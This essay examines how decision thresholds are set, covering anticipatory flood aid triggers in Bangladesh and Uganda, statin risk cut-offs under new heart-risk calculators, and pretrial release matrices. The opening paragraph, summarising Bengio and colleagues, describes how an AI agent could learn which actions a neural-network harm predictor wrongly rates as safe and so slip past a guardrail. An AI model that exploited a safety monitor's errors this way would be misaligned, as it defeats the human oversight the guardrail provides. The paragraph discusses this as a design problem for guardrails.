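Bengio and colleagues list several problems with turning these rules into a working guardrail. One is that the guardrail may be too cautious. A simple theory could fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so more data would not necessarily make the guardrail less strict. They suggest letting the system learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Another problem is that a real predictor would be a neural network that only approximates the right probabilities. An agent that proposes many actions might learn which ones the network wrongly rates as safe. If the network rated those actions as very safe, a stricter harm cut-off would do little to stop the agent.

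## Flood forecasts that release aid money

Aid agencies already use thresholds like the guardrail's. In what they call anticipatory action, they spend money once a forecast passes an agreed number, without debating it again. Before the flood season, an agency and its donors agree on that number (the trigger), a plan for who will do what, and the money to pay for it.

Aid agencies agree on forecast triggers in advance because warnings alone often led to no action. Forecasters warned for 11 months before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) reports that donors covered only 47% of the main aid appeal during months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the famine declaration, they had given more than the original request, but by then conditions had worsened so much that the appeal had nearly doubled. The paper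 mentions two causes that a written rule can address: nobody was clearly responsible for acting on a warning, and anyone who spent money on a disaster that never came could expect to be blamed. With an agreed trigger, the person on duty has less to fear, because others have already accepted the risk of a false alarm.

### The Bangladesh trigger

In 2020, the UN tried this along the Jamuna, a flood-prone river in northern Bangladesh. Heads of UN agencies endorsed the plan on 25 June and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it the next day, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The trigger had two stages, both tied to a river gauge at Bahadurabad:

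- Readiness: ten days ahead, a global flood model called GloFAS gives a chance of more than 50% that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. At this stage CERF releases the money and agencies start preparing, for example by phoning households to check their details.
- Activation: the national flood centre's five-day forecast has the water rising above 20.35 metres. At this stage the agencies deliver the aid.

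*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) explains how planners set the 20.35-metre trigger. The government's danger level at the gauge is 19.5 metres, above which floods are likely to damage nearby crops and homesteads. The planners wanted to act only in severe floods, so they started one metre higher, at 20.5 metres, which the river reached about once in ten years. At that height water covers the floors of typical houses, and local people said this is when they have to leave. Because the five-day forecast was off by 15 to 30 centimetres on average, the planners then lowered the trigger by 15 centimetres, which makes missed floods less likely and false alarms more likely.

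This is better than using a single $\alpha$ to cover both concern about harm and distrust of the predictor, because the planners know which 15 centimetres to reconsider if the flood forecast improves.

The activation stage doesn't include a probability, because the national centre issues a single best guess. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, a forecast of exactly 20.35 metres would mean a chance of roughly a fifth to a third that the river reaches 20.5 metres, the level the planners cared about. However, Hassan also reports that forecasts four and five days ahead ran about 30 to 40 centimetres too low, which would raise the chance to well over half. The people who approved the plan couldn't have read the probability of a severe flood from the water level at which they would act.

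The flood probability from GloFAS passed 50% on Saturday 4 July. The national centre's five-day forecast showed the river falling, although longer-range forecasts agreed with GloFAS. Under the rule, the five-day forecast didn't matter yet, and CERF allocated the money within four hours, its fastest allocation until then. Without a rule, somebody would have had to defend spending money on a flood that the five-day forecast didn't show.

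On 11 July, the national centre forecast that the river would pass 20.35 metres on 15 July. Hassan adds that the rule required the water to stay that high for three days. A five-day forecast couldn't cover three days of a flood that would start on the fourth day, so the monitoring team consulted three longer-range models before activating. Even with this rule, the people on duty had to use some judgement. The river passed the trigger level on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast, and stayed above it for six and a half days.

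The three-day condition had already kept CERF from releasing money that summer. On 29 June, three days after the plan's approval, the river rose above 20.35 metres, but it fell back below that level after 39 hours.

Hassan also reports how the two stages would have worked since 1987. The flow in GloFAS reached the readiness level in 1988, 1995, 2003, 2004 and 2019, but the river reached the activation level in only two of those years, 1988 and 2019. The river also reached the activation level in 2013, 2016 and 2017, when there would have been no readiness alarm. The readiness stage would therefore have given three false alarms, correctly warned of two floods and missed three others.

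Five floods are too few to measure an error rate well. The errors are less serious than they look, because preparing in vain wastes less money than paying in vain, and the plan allowed CERF to release the money at the second stage even if the first had failed. But when the readiness alarm misses a flood, the agencies lose about five days of preparation. They needed those days in 2020, when the first payments went out on the day the river passed the trigger level.

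### What the payments achieved

The World Food Programme (WFP) sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks of food spending. The Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* values each payment at $53, so the payments totaled about $1.2 million. Other UN agencies gave out goods such as animal feed and hygiene kits. The whole scheme directly reached 321,715 people out of a planned 390,000, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

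Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) evaluated the cash payments in *The Importance of Being Early*. There was no time for a randomised trial, but WFP had chosen a single mobile-payment company, bKash, so that it could deliver the money quickly. Households on the same aid lists without a working bKash account received nothing, and the researchers used them as a comparison group. Since 97% of the sample had access to some kind of digital wallet, having one with bKash was partly a matter of luck. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, interviewers phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had not. They carried out a smaller survey at five months.

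| Outcome | Comparison households | Households selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The right-hand column adds the estimated effect to the comparison group's average. The difference in hunger is the most striking result, but it relies on what people remembered five months later. The other results come from the first survey and are modest. By five months, the comparison households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, though adults in the paid group were eating better.

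The two groups may have differed before the flood. The paid group had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no earlier data on income or wealth. The results for food and life satisfaction were similar among people with no schooling, so education is unlikely to explain them. The researchers also can't tell whether people prepared because they had cash or because they took the unexpected payment as a warning of a flood.

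For a decision rule, the bigger gap is that the study compares early cash with no cash, whereas the alternative to paying on a forecast is paying after the flood, when an agency can see who needs help. CERF's cash arrived about 100 days after the peak of the 2019 flood, so the comparison households show roughly what people go through while waiting for ordinary aid. But an agency might be able to pay within a week of a flood, and Pople and colleagues say their design cannot show whether paying beforehand is better than that. They found hints that each extra day of notice helped, but these were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Nobody can calculate a good threshold for this scheme without knowing how much more loss early payment prevents than fast payment after a flood.

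### What a 50% trigger implies

Under Richardson's cost-loss rule, an agency acts when the forecast probability of a flood reaches the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. If acting costs 1 and saves 5, this threshold is 20%. An agency that acts on 100 calibrated forecasts of exactly 20% will act in vain about 80 times. The rule is designed to allow these false alarms so that the agency also acts before the roughly 20 floods that do occur.

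With the same costs, an agency that waits for a 50% forecast misses the chance to spend 100 to prevent losses of 200 over 100 forecasts of 40%. Under the simple rule, a 50% trigger makes sense only if acting costs half as much as it saves when a flood comes. Otherwise, the agency must be giving weight to some other drawback of acting when no flood comes.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues allow for this with an extra cost, $\Delta C$, which arises only when no disaster follows. It could be damage to the agency's reputation or the expense of returning supplies to a warehouse. Write $C$ for the ordinary cost and $L$ for the avoidable loss. For forecasts of a given probability $p$, their condition for acting becomes

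$$pL > C + (1-p)\,\Delta C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C + \Delta C}{L + \Delta C}$$

With $C = 1$ and $L = 5$, each threshold implies a total cost of acting in vain:

| Total cost of acting in vain ($C + \Delta C$) | Act when the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 9.3 | 70% |

Someone who insists on a 50% threshold is treating a false alarm as four times as bad as wasting the money spent. This might be reasonable for an evacuation, since people who leave home for nothing may not leave the next time, but it is hard to justify for cash. Pople and colleagues point out that money sent before a flood that never comes still goes to poor families, who mostly spend it on food. If 60% of the money's value is kept, a false alarm wastes only 40% of it and the threshold falls to 9%.

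In Bangladesh, the 50% threshold applied to the readiness stage, where the actions were even cheaper, which is a reason to set it lower. Hassan explains the thresholds by the rarity of the floods and the accuracy of the forecasts, and doesn't derive them from costs and losses.

Checking whether a trigger is worthwhile on average can also lead an agency to choose the wrong trigger. The 2015 paper's full condition compares acting on every forecast above the trigger with never acting. Suppose an agency gets 100 forecasts of 10% and 100 of 40%. If it acts on all of them, it spends 200 and saves 250, so a 10% trigger passes the test. But acting on the 10% forecasts costs 100 and saves only 50. If the agency acts only on the 40% forecasts, it spends 100 and saves 200, which raises the net gain from 50 to 100.

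### Who chooses the number

*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-documented case of choosing how many false alarms to accept, a Red Cross pilot in north-eastern Uganda. The Uganda Red Cross held two workshops with disaster managers, volunteers, the national weather service and district officials. The managers considered the costs of acting successfully, failing to act and acting in vain, first alone and then as a group. They then estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain.

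They agreed on about five for three actions: giving out water containers and purification tablets, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of them would not accept evacuating people in vain at all. This has happened before, as in 1995, when the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people and the dykes held.

The team asked residents which actions would help, but disaster managers, who take the blame for false alarms, decided how many were tolerable. Residents suffer most from a missed flood, and a family at risk of cholera might happily accept nine unnecessary deliveries of chlorine tablets for one that came in time.

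The answer of 50% may also mean less than it seems to, because the researchers note that people often say 50% when they aren't sure. The researchers still used it as a limit on the share of actions that could be in vain. This is different from acting only when the forecast probability reaches 50%. An agency that acts on every forecast above 30% could still be right more than half the time, because many of those forecasts will be well above 30%.

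That share also depends on what counts as a success. The tablets last 30 days, so the team counted any flood within those 30 days as a success, even if the forecast was for a particular day. This is sensible for handing out tablets, but it lowers the false-alarm rate without improving the forecast.

The team then had to find a trigger that would keep false alarms within the managers' limit, using a river record of only 2,014 days. They resampled the record 10,000 times and estimated a 24% risk that a trigger of 30% would exceed the limit, compared with 19% for a trigger of 50% and 18% for one of 70%. The record was too short to give much reason to prefer one trigger over the others. The first activation came in November 2015, and one of the project areas reported flooding afterwards. For later plans, Ficchì and other researchers worked with the Uganda Red Cross to choose locations and triggers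 using 21 years of past forecasts.

Other groups have chosen very different thresholds. In Britain, emergency responders said they could do little more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alarms were correct. In one study, flooding followed 9 of the 36 rainfall alerts they received, or 25%. If acting costs 1 and saves 5 when a flood follows, acting on all 36 alerts would cost 36 and save 45. At those costs, the responders were turning down alerts worth acting on.

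In northern Bangladesh, a project by CARE and two other charities starts its first set of actions when the chance of flooding reaches 60% and its second at 75%, according to RIMES's *Fifteen day-ahead flood forecasts saved livelihoods in Bangladesh*. The first set includes passing on the forecast and identifying vulnerable households. These actions cost very little, so under the cost-loss rule they should start at a much lower probability.

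### Budgets and revised triggers

A limited budget is a better reason for a high threshold. Suppose a fund can pay for only one action, which costs 1 and saves 5 if a flood comes, and the current forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding. Acting now gains 0.5 on average. But if there is a 60% chance that a forecast of 80% will arrive before the fund expires, waiting gains 1.8 on average. The agency should wait, even though 30% is above the 20% threshold that would be right if the fund could pay every time.

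The Red Cross pilots had fixed funds of €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest dividing such a fund among the possible forecast levels in proportion to the chance of disaster at each. If the share for a level is too small to pay for any useful action, the agency drops that level and divides the money again. The size of the fund therefore helps determine which warnings people act on. If a donor later doubles the fund, the agency should probably lower the trigger, but a future manager will know this only if someone recorded that the trigger was chosen to fit the budget.

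Triggers also need revising when the river changes. The Jamuna rose above 20.35 metres in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, although planners had set that trigger for a flood expected once in ten years. Hassan suggests climate change or a silted river bed as possible causes. The once-in-ten-years level is 20 centimetres higher when calculated only from data since 1991. Raising the trigger by that much would make the money last longer, but people's floors would still flood at the old height. Whether to raise it depends on whether the scheme is for rare floods or for floods that force people out of their homes, and planners can't decide that from statistics.

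After the 2020 flood, the Bangladesh Red Crescent and WFP wanted the readiness forecast to come 15 days ahead instead of 10. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Bangladesh* page lists another report on the trigger, dated June 2023.

The Red Cross now runs anticipatory action through formal plans called Early Action Protocols. PrepareCenter's *Plan Development*, a guide for national Red Cross societies, requires each plan to specify the harm, the trigger, the people responsible and the funding in advance. The IFRC, the international federation of these societies, reports that Uganda's flood protocol, approved in May 2021 with a budget of 348,761 Swiss francs, reached its trigger on 15 November 2023 and assisted 11,201 people.

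These protocols are paid for from a shared emergency fund, which allocated a record 12.7 million francs, 16% of its total, to anticipatory action in 2025. The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), which covers a simplified version of the protocols, lists false activations among the risks to their financial sustainability. It also reports that the budget cap, which is the same for every simplified plan, leaves too little for more extreme events. Because the fund is shared, a false alarm in one country can leave less money for a flood in another. People who set a trigger using only their own country's costs and losses will miss this effect.

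## Heart-risk scores and the threshold for statins

The trigger on the Jamuna became outdated because the river changed, but a threshold can also become outdated because the forecast improves. In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (AHA) began recommending statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with at least a 7.5% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. In 2023, the AHA released a new calculator that roughly halved the average person's estimated risk. Switching calculators did not change anyone's health, but if the threshold stayed at 7.5%, millions of people would no longer qualify for statins.

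### How the panel arrived at 7.5%

The 2013 rule applied to people aged 40 to 75 who had no heart disease or diabetes and whose LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, was neither very low nor very high. Stone, Robinson and colleagues (2014) explain in *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Treatment of Blood Cholesterol* how the expert panel chose the threshold. The panel used the placebo groups of three trials to estimate how often such people have heart attacks and strokes without treatment, and took side-effect rates from pooled analyses of many trials.

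Moderate-intensity statins prevent about 30% of heart attacks and strokes and high-intensity statins about 45%, at most levels of starting risk. A person at higher risk therefore gains more from the same pill. The main side effect is diabetes, with about 0.1 extra cases a year per 100 people on moderate-intensity statins and 0.3 on high-intensity ones. Muscle disease and bleeding strokes are much rarer. Multiplying these figures out over ten years, as an illustration, gives the following totals per 100 people:

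| Ten-year risk | Events prevented, moderate intensity | Extra diabetes, moderate intensity | Events prevented, high intensity | Extra diabetes, high intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2.3 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 3% | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |

The panel found a clear benefit from both moderate-intensity and high-intensity statins at a risk of 7.5% and above. Between 5% and 7.5%, it thought the trade-off less clear and advised doctors to consider only moderate-intensity statins. The table fits this advice if a case of diabetes counts the same as a heart attack. The benefits then equal the harms at a risk of 3.3% for moderate-intensity statins and 6.7% for high-intensity ones.

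But the panel also wrote that a heart attack or stroke is a "much greater harm to health status" than a diagnosis of diabetes, without saying how much greater. If the harm were five times as great, the break-even points would fall to 0.7% and 1.3%, far below the threshold the panel chose. So the panel must have weighed something besides the harms it listed, perhaps the burden of taking a pill every day or the shortage of trials in people at low risk. It seems to have chosen 7.5% because it felt sure that statins help at that level of risk, but that may not be the level at which they start to be worth taking.

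Britain's guideline body, NICE, was then using a very different threshold, recommending statins above a ten-year risk of 20%, according to EBSCO's *New ACC/AHA Guidelines for Statins/Calculator Overestimates Risk*. Nayor and Vasan (2016), in *Recent Update to the US Cholesterol Treatment Guidelines*, estimate that the American rule made about 13 million more people eligible for statins, partly because of its threshold and partly because of the calculator that came with it.

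### A calculator that overestimated risk

That calculator used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which were fitted to data from five studies, with separate versions by sex and race. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* cites evidence that the equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%. If so, a person with a score of 7.5% would have a real risk of 4.2% to 5.4%.

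In 2023, the AHA released the PREVENT equations to replace the old ones. Researchers built them from data on more than 3 million adults, some of it from ordinary medical records. They use kidney function, leave out race, and extend the age range to 30 to 79. They can also estimate risk over 30 years. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates* (Anderson, Wilson and Sussman, 2024) found that the average ten-year risk in a national sample was 8.0% with the old equations and 4.3% with PREVENT. If the same ratio holds at the threshold, an old score of 7.5% corresponds to a PREVENT score of about 4%.

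It is less clear that PREVENT gives the right risk estimate for this decision. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared the risks predicted by both sets of equations with patients' actual outcomes in a large American cohort. The old equations overestimated risk in the cohort as a whole. Among people not taking statins, however, PREVENT underestimated risk, while the old equations came close to the observed risk except in the highest-risk tenth.

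A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. Statins reduce heart attacks, so in a population where many people take them, a predictor can match the observed frequency and still understate the risk of going untreated. People who don't take statins may differ from other patients in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle how large the error is. But the statins that doctors prescribed using the old equations may account for some of the equations' apparent overestimate.

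### Keeping the old cut-off

When the AHA released PREVENT, an accompanying statement said that doctors could use it within the existing guidelines. Two research groups calculated what would happen if doctors did so and kept the 7.5% threshold.

Anderson and colleagues estimated that the number of adults who qualify for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 17.3 million people would lose the recommendation, including 4.1 million who were already taking statins. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated that the number of people eligible for statins would fall by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. These totals are higher because they include people with other reasons to take a statin, such as a past heart attack, and everyone already taking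 one.

Those large totals understate the change's effect on people whose treatment depends on the score. Among adults who take no statin and have no other reason to take one, the number who qualify would fall from 19.3 million to 5.0 million. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found a similar drop (78%) among patients at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics who were not on statins. Only four of the 7,765 people in Diao and colleagues' sample would newly qualify, all with poor kidney function.

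Diao and colleagues projected the health effects by assuming that people would keep following recommendations at the current rate of about 40%. The 14.3 million lost recommendations would then mean 5.78 million fewer people on statins. Over ten years, this would lead to about 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes and 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes. PREVENT would also make fewer people eligible for blood-pressure drugs. Including this effect raises the projection to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes.

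For statins alone, that is about four extra heart attacks or strokes for every three cases of diabetes avoided. If a heart attack is much worse than diabetes, as the 2013 panel judged, most of these people should probably keep their statin recommendation, unless the other drawbacks of treatment are large. The projection also assumes that PREVENT's risk estimates are accurate. If PREVENT underestimates risk in people who don't take statins, the actual number of extra heart attacks would be higher.

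Anderson was less worried. In University of Michigan's *Statins for heart disease prevention could be recommended for far fewer Americans*, he called the result an opportunity to focus on the patients at highest risk. Of the people who would still qualify for statins under PREVENT, 15.8 million weren't taking one. A clinic with limited time, like an aid agency with a fixed fund, may prevent more heart attacks by reaching those patients first. But a clinic with time for both groups gains nothing by turning away the lower-risk patients who would no longer qualify.

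### Net benefit and decision curves

Statisticians have a method for comparing predictors that takes the threshold into account. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 under the name decision curve analysis. Its central quantity is net benefit:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $p_t$ is the threshold. In the statin case, a true positive is someone the rule selects for treatment who would have had a heart attack or stroke without it. A false positive is someone the rule selects who would have stayed well without it. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the threshold determines who gets treatment and that its odds set how heavily each false positive counts. At a threshold of 7.5%, about 12 false positives cancel out one true positive.

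A decision curve plots the net benefit of using a predictor over a range of thresholds, next to the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Measures of how well a predictor ranks patients, or how well calibrated it is, can't show by themselves whether using it would do more good than treating everyone.

An invented example shows what this means for statins. Of 1,000 people, 200 have a true ten-year risk of 12%, 300 have a risk of 5%, and 500 have a risk of 2%. An old calculator nearly doubles each of these, to 22%, 9% and 4%, while a new one gets them right. With a cut-off of 7.5%, the old calculator selects 500 people and the new one only 200. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people, first for someone who really wants to treat at a true risk of 7.5% and then for someone who really wants to treat at 4%:

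| Who gets a statin | Wants to treat at 7.5% | Wants to treat at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −28.1 | 9.4 |
| The 500 above 7.5% on the old calculator | 1.6 | 19.8 |
| The 200 above 7.5% on the new calculator | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The better calculator is a clear improvement for someone who intends to treat at a true risk of 7.5%. But if they intend to treat at 4%, switching calculators without changing the cut-off makes things worse, even though every prediction is now correct. Lowering the cut-off to 4% fixes this by selecting the same 500 people as before.

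### The trade-off behind 7.5%

A threshold of 7.5% implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, since 92.5/7.5 is 12.3. But if people who scored 7.5% on the old equations really had a risk of 4%, doctors who followed the guideline were acting as if the ratio were 24. Nobody chose that ratio, which resulted from applying the panel's threshold to scores from a calculator that was in error.

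The switch to PREVENT requires choosing which ratio to keep. The panel took its event rates from trials, so it presumably meant a real risk of 7.5%. On that reading, doctors had been recommending statins to millions of people whom the panel never intended to treat, and keeping the cut-off would finally put its rule into practice. However, a true risk of 4% is above the break-even point for moderate-intensity statins, even if diabetes counts the same as a heart attack. The threshold may therefore have been too high, in which case the calculator's error improved the rule by offsetting it.

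A threshold can fit a predictor's errors in this way without anyone noticing, and correcting the errors then changes the decisions. For statins, nobody had recorded an allowance for error that could later be removed, as the 15 centimetres in Bangladesh could.

The ratios of 12 and 24 are also too simple, because a statin prevents only some heart attacks. They compare treating someone who is going to have a heart attack with treating someone who isn't, but about seven in ten of the first group will have one anyway on a moderate-intensity statin. To find out how bad a heart attack would have to be, let $V$ be the harm of one heart attack or stroke, $r$ the share of them that treatment prevents, and $h$ the total burden of ten years on the drug, including side effects. Everyone who takes the drug bears that burden, so treatment is worthwhile when

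$$p\,r\,V > h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{h}{rV}$$

With $r$ at 30%, each threshold has two different readings:

| Threshold (true risk) | Needless treatments that equal one missed case | Ten-year courses of statins that equal one heart attack or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 12 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 67 |
| 4% | 24 | 83 |
| 3% | 32 | 111 |

The right-hand column also shows how many people must take the drug for ten years to prevent one event. According to an editorial from the American Academy of Family Physicians, this number is about 33 for a risk of 7.5%, which is between the figures of 44 for moderate-intensity statins and 30 for high-intensity statins. A patient would probably find 44 people taking a pill for ten years easier to think about than a ratio of 12 to 1.

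Even this version assumes that everyone gets the same proportional benefit. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a critical review, points out that two people with the same risk can gain different amounts, depending on their age, their untreated LDL and whether they keep taking the pills. If treatment prevented 40% of events in one person and 20% in another, and both felt the same way about taking pills and about having a heart attack, the second person's threshold should be twice as high. The review argues that future models should predict the benefit of treatment as well as the risk.

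### The new thresholds

American guideline writers changed their thresholds when they adopted PREVENT, starting with the blood-pressure guideline in 2025. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guideline used to recommend drugs for people with mildly raised blood pressure at a ten-year risk of 10% on the old equations, and now recommends them at 7.5% on PREVENT. The new risk figure includes heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

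The cholesterol guideline followed in March 2026. As Khan and Eaton summarise it in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, it recommends a statin at a ten-year PREVENT risk of 5% or more. Under the guideline, a statin is reasonable at a risk of 3% to 5% after the doctor and patient discuss it. Below 3%, a statin is still reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 if their LDL is 160 to 189 or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

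An excerpt in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) gives the reasons for the ten-year thresholds. PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those from the old equations. A PREVENT threshold of 3% selects about as many Americans as a 5% threshold did with those equations. In trials of people without heart disease, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at ten-year event rates of 3% and above.

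Only the trial evidence bears directly on whether someone at 3% should take a statin. Matching the number of people keeps treatment rates steady and spares doctors and patients a confusing reversal, but it also preserves whatever trade-off the old calculator's errors had produced. If the old equations had been twice as far off, the same method would have led to a lower threshold, even with the same drug and side effects. According to the critical review, no trial has compared people who start treatment at the new thresholds with people who wait.

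The 5% threshold doesn't fully make up for the lower scores. By Anderson and colleagues' averages, a PREVENT score of 5% corresponds to about 9% on the old equations, so the main recommendation has become slightly stricter. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the two changes. Switching to PREVENT at 7.5% removes 10.4 million people, and lowering the threshold to 5% restores 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

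*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* examined 506 participants in MESA, a long-running American study of heart disease, who qualified for statins under the old rule but not under the new one. Within ten years, 4.9% of them had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. That rate is almost exactly the new threshold of 5%, so anyone who accepts that threshold should be nearly indifferent between treating them and not.

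The weaker recommendations affect far more people. Including them, Diao and colleagues estimate that the guideline makes 20.8 million more people eligible for statins, mainly because of the 30-year criterion. The University of Michigan's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* reports an estimate of 21.5 million, which brings the eligible share of adults aged 30 to 79 to just under 57%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts the increase at nearly 25 million.

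Redefining the event from a heart attack within ten years to one within 30 had a bigger effect than the new equations and the lower threshold combined. It also changed the trade-off. If 100 people with a 30-year risk of 10% take moderate-intensity statins for 30 years, the 2013 panel's rates imply about 3 fewer heart attacks or strokes and 3 more cases of diabetes. At the old threshold of 7.5% over ten years, statins prevented more than two heart attacks or strokes for each additional case of diabetes. Supporters would reply that these rates come from short trials and that keeping LDL low for decades should prevent more than 30% of events. That may well be right, but the case for treating a healthy 40-year-old depends on it much more than the case for treating a 65-year-old.

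### One threshold or a choice for each patient

The ratio of harms behind a threshold is "typically subjective", according to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, and varies between doctors and between patients. A single national threshold therefore can't suit every patient. Someone who watched a parent live with a severe stroke might accept 100 ten-year courses of statins per event prevented, and so should start moderate-intensity statins at a risk of 3.3%. Someone who hates taking pills and would accept only 20 courses should wait until their risk reaches 17%.

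The 2013 panel agreed that the doctor and patient should make the final decision together. KevinMD's *Cholesterol guidelines emphasize patient preference* (2013) welcomed this but complained that the guideline's presentation didn't make a balanced discussion easy. The editorial from the American Academy of Family Physicians objected that the guideline didn't make clear when doctors should recommend a statin and when merely to discuss one. It suggested a grey zone, for example from 7.5% to 12.5%, in which patients would take the drug if they worried more about heart attacks than about side effects. A grey zone also makes sense because different calculators can disagree by 20% to 30%, so nobody can reliably distinguish the risks of people just above and just below a 7.5% cutoff.

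The case for a national threshold is mostly practical. The 2013 panel wanted a rule that was easy to use in an ordinary appointment, and few patients arrive knowing how many years of pills they would take to avoid a stroke. Many will do what the doctor suggests, so the doctor needs a sensible starting point. Diao and colleagues' projection of extra heart attacks assumes that people's treatment follows the recommendation. If every patient decided by their own values, moving the threshold would hardly change who takes statins.

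Leaving more to discussion could also widen existing racial gaps in treatment. Diao and colleagues note in their 2026 study that Black and Hispanic adults are already less likely than White adults at the same level of risk to receive the statins that guidelines recommend. But a uniform threshold doesn't treat groups quite equally either. In validation data for PREVENT, observed risk rose 1.26 times as fast as predicted risk among Black adults and 1.06 times as fast among White adults. If those figures were simple multipliers, a score of 5% would mean a true risk of 6.3% for a Black patient and 5.3% for a White patient. Using 5% as the threshold for both would then mean counting one missed case as equal to 15 needless treatments for the Black patient and 18 for the White patient.

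For a drug as cheap and safe as a statin, a low national threshold seems reasonable if patients can refuse, since anyone who dislikes the pills can stop taking them. The 2026 guideline comes close to this by reserving risks of 3% to 5% for discussion, but its advice on tailoring the decision is mostly about measuring risk better. Doctors are to "personalize" the estimate with facts such as family history, then scan the heart's arteries for calcium if they are still unsure. The guideline also recommends decision aids to help patients understand their risk, but a patient who understands a 4% risk may still need someone to ask how much they would mind taking the pills.

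## Pretrial risk scores and the release matrix

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can wait for trial at home, and on what conditions. Unlike a patient advised to take a statin, the person cannot ignore the decision. They are still legally innocent, so the usual reason for holding them is a forecast that they will miss court or commit a crime. Courts increasingly get this forecast from a statistical tool, and one of the best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

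The PSA itself only makes predictions. *PSA Scoring App*, a page about the software that calculates the scores, lists three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Each person gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and some also get a flag for violence. The formula uses their age and criminal record but not their race or gender.

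Local officials write a separate grid, called a release conditions matrix, that turns the scores into a recommendation, such as court date reminders or regular check-ins. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from APPR, the national initiative that supports the PSA, advises them to follow state law and local policy and to consider their resources. A county with few supervision officers may therefore recommend supervision for fewer people than its neighbour does, even if the people it arrests are just as likely to offend.

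### One city's matrix

City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* sorts people into five risk levels. Some pairs of scores have no level, so the rows differ in length:

| Missed-court score | Risk levels, in order of rising new-arrest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| 6 | 5, 5, 5 |

A violence flag adds one level.

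This table contains several value judgements. Everyone in the bottom row, with a missed-court score of 6, is at level 5, however low their new-arrest score. The city therefore treats a very high chance of missing court as seriously as a high chance of a new arrest, although a missed hearing mostly wastes the court's time and a new crime may have a victim. Someone who thought missed hearings mattered much less would have assigned different levels to that row using the same scores.

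It's hard to calculate the implied trade-off because a score of 4 is not a probability. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells each jurisdiction to check the PSA against its own records, before using it if possible, and to repeat the check every few years. Until a county has done this, its officials don't know how often people with a score of 4 get arrested there, but they can still use a matrix that goes straight from scores to conditions.

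Counties also treat the same scores differently, so someone could face a demand for money in one county and closer supervision in another. Dane County, Wisconsin, uses its matrix to recommend either cash bail, which people must pay before leaving jail, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. APPR says a matrix should never include financial conditions or detention. In Davis County, Utah, a framework that Utah Courts publishes allows stricter conditions for violent and certain other offences. The Bureau of Justice Assistance reproduces a sample matrix from Mesa County, Colorado, that combines risk with the seriousness of the charge.

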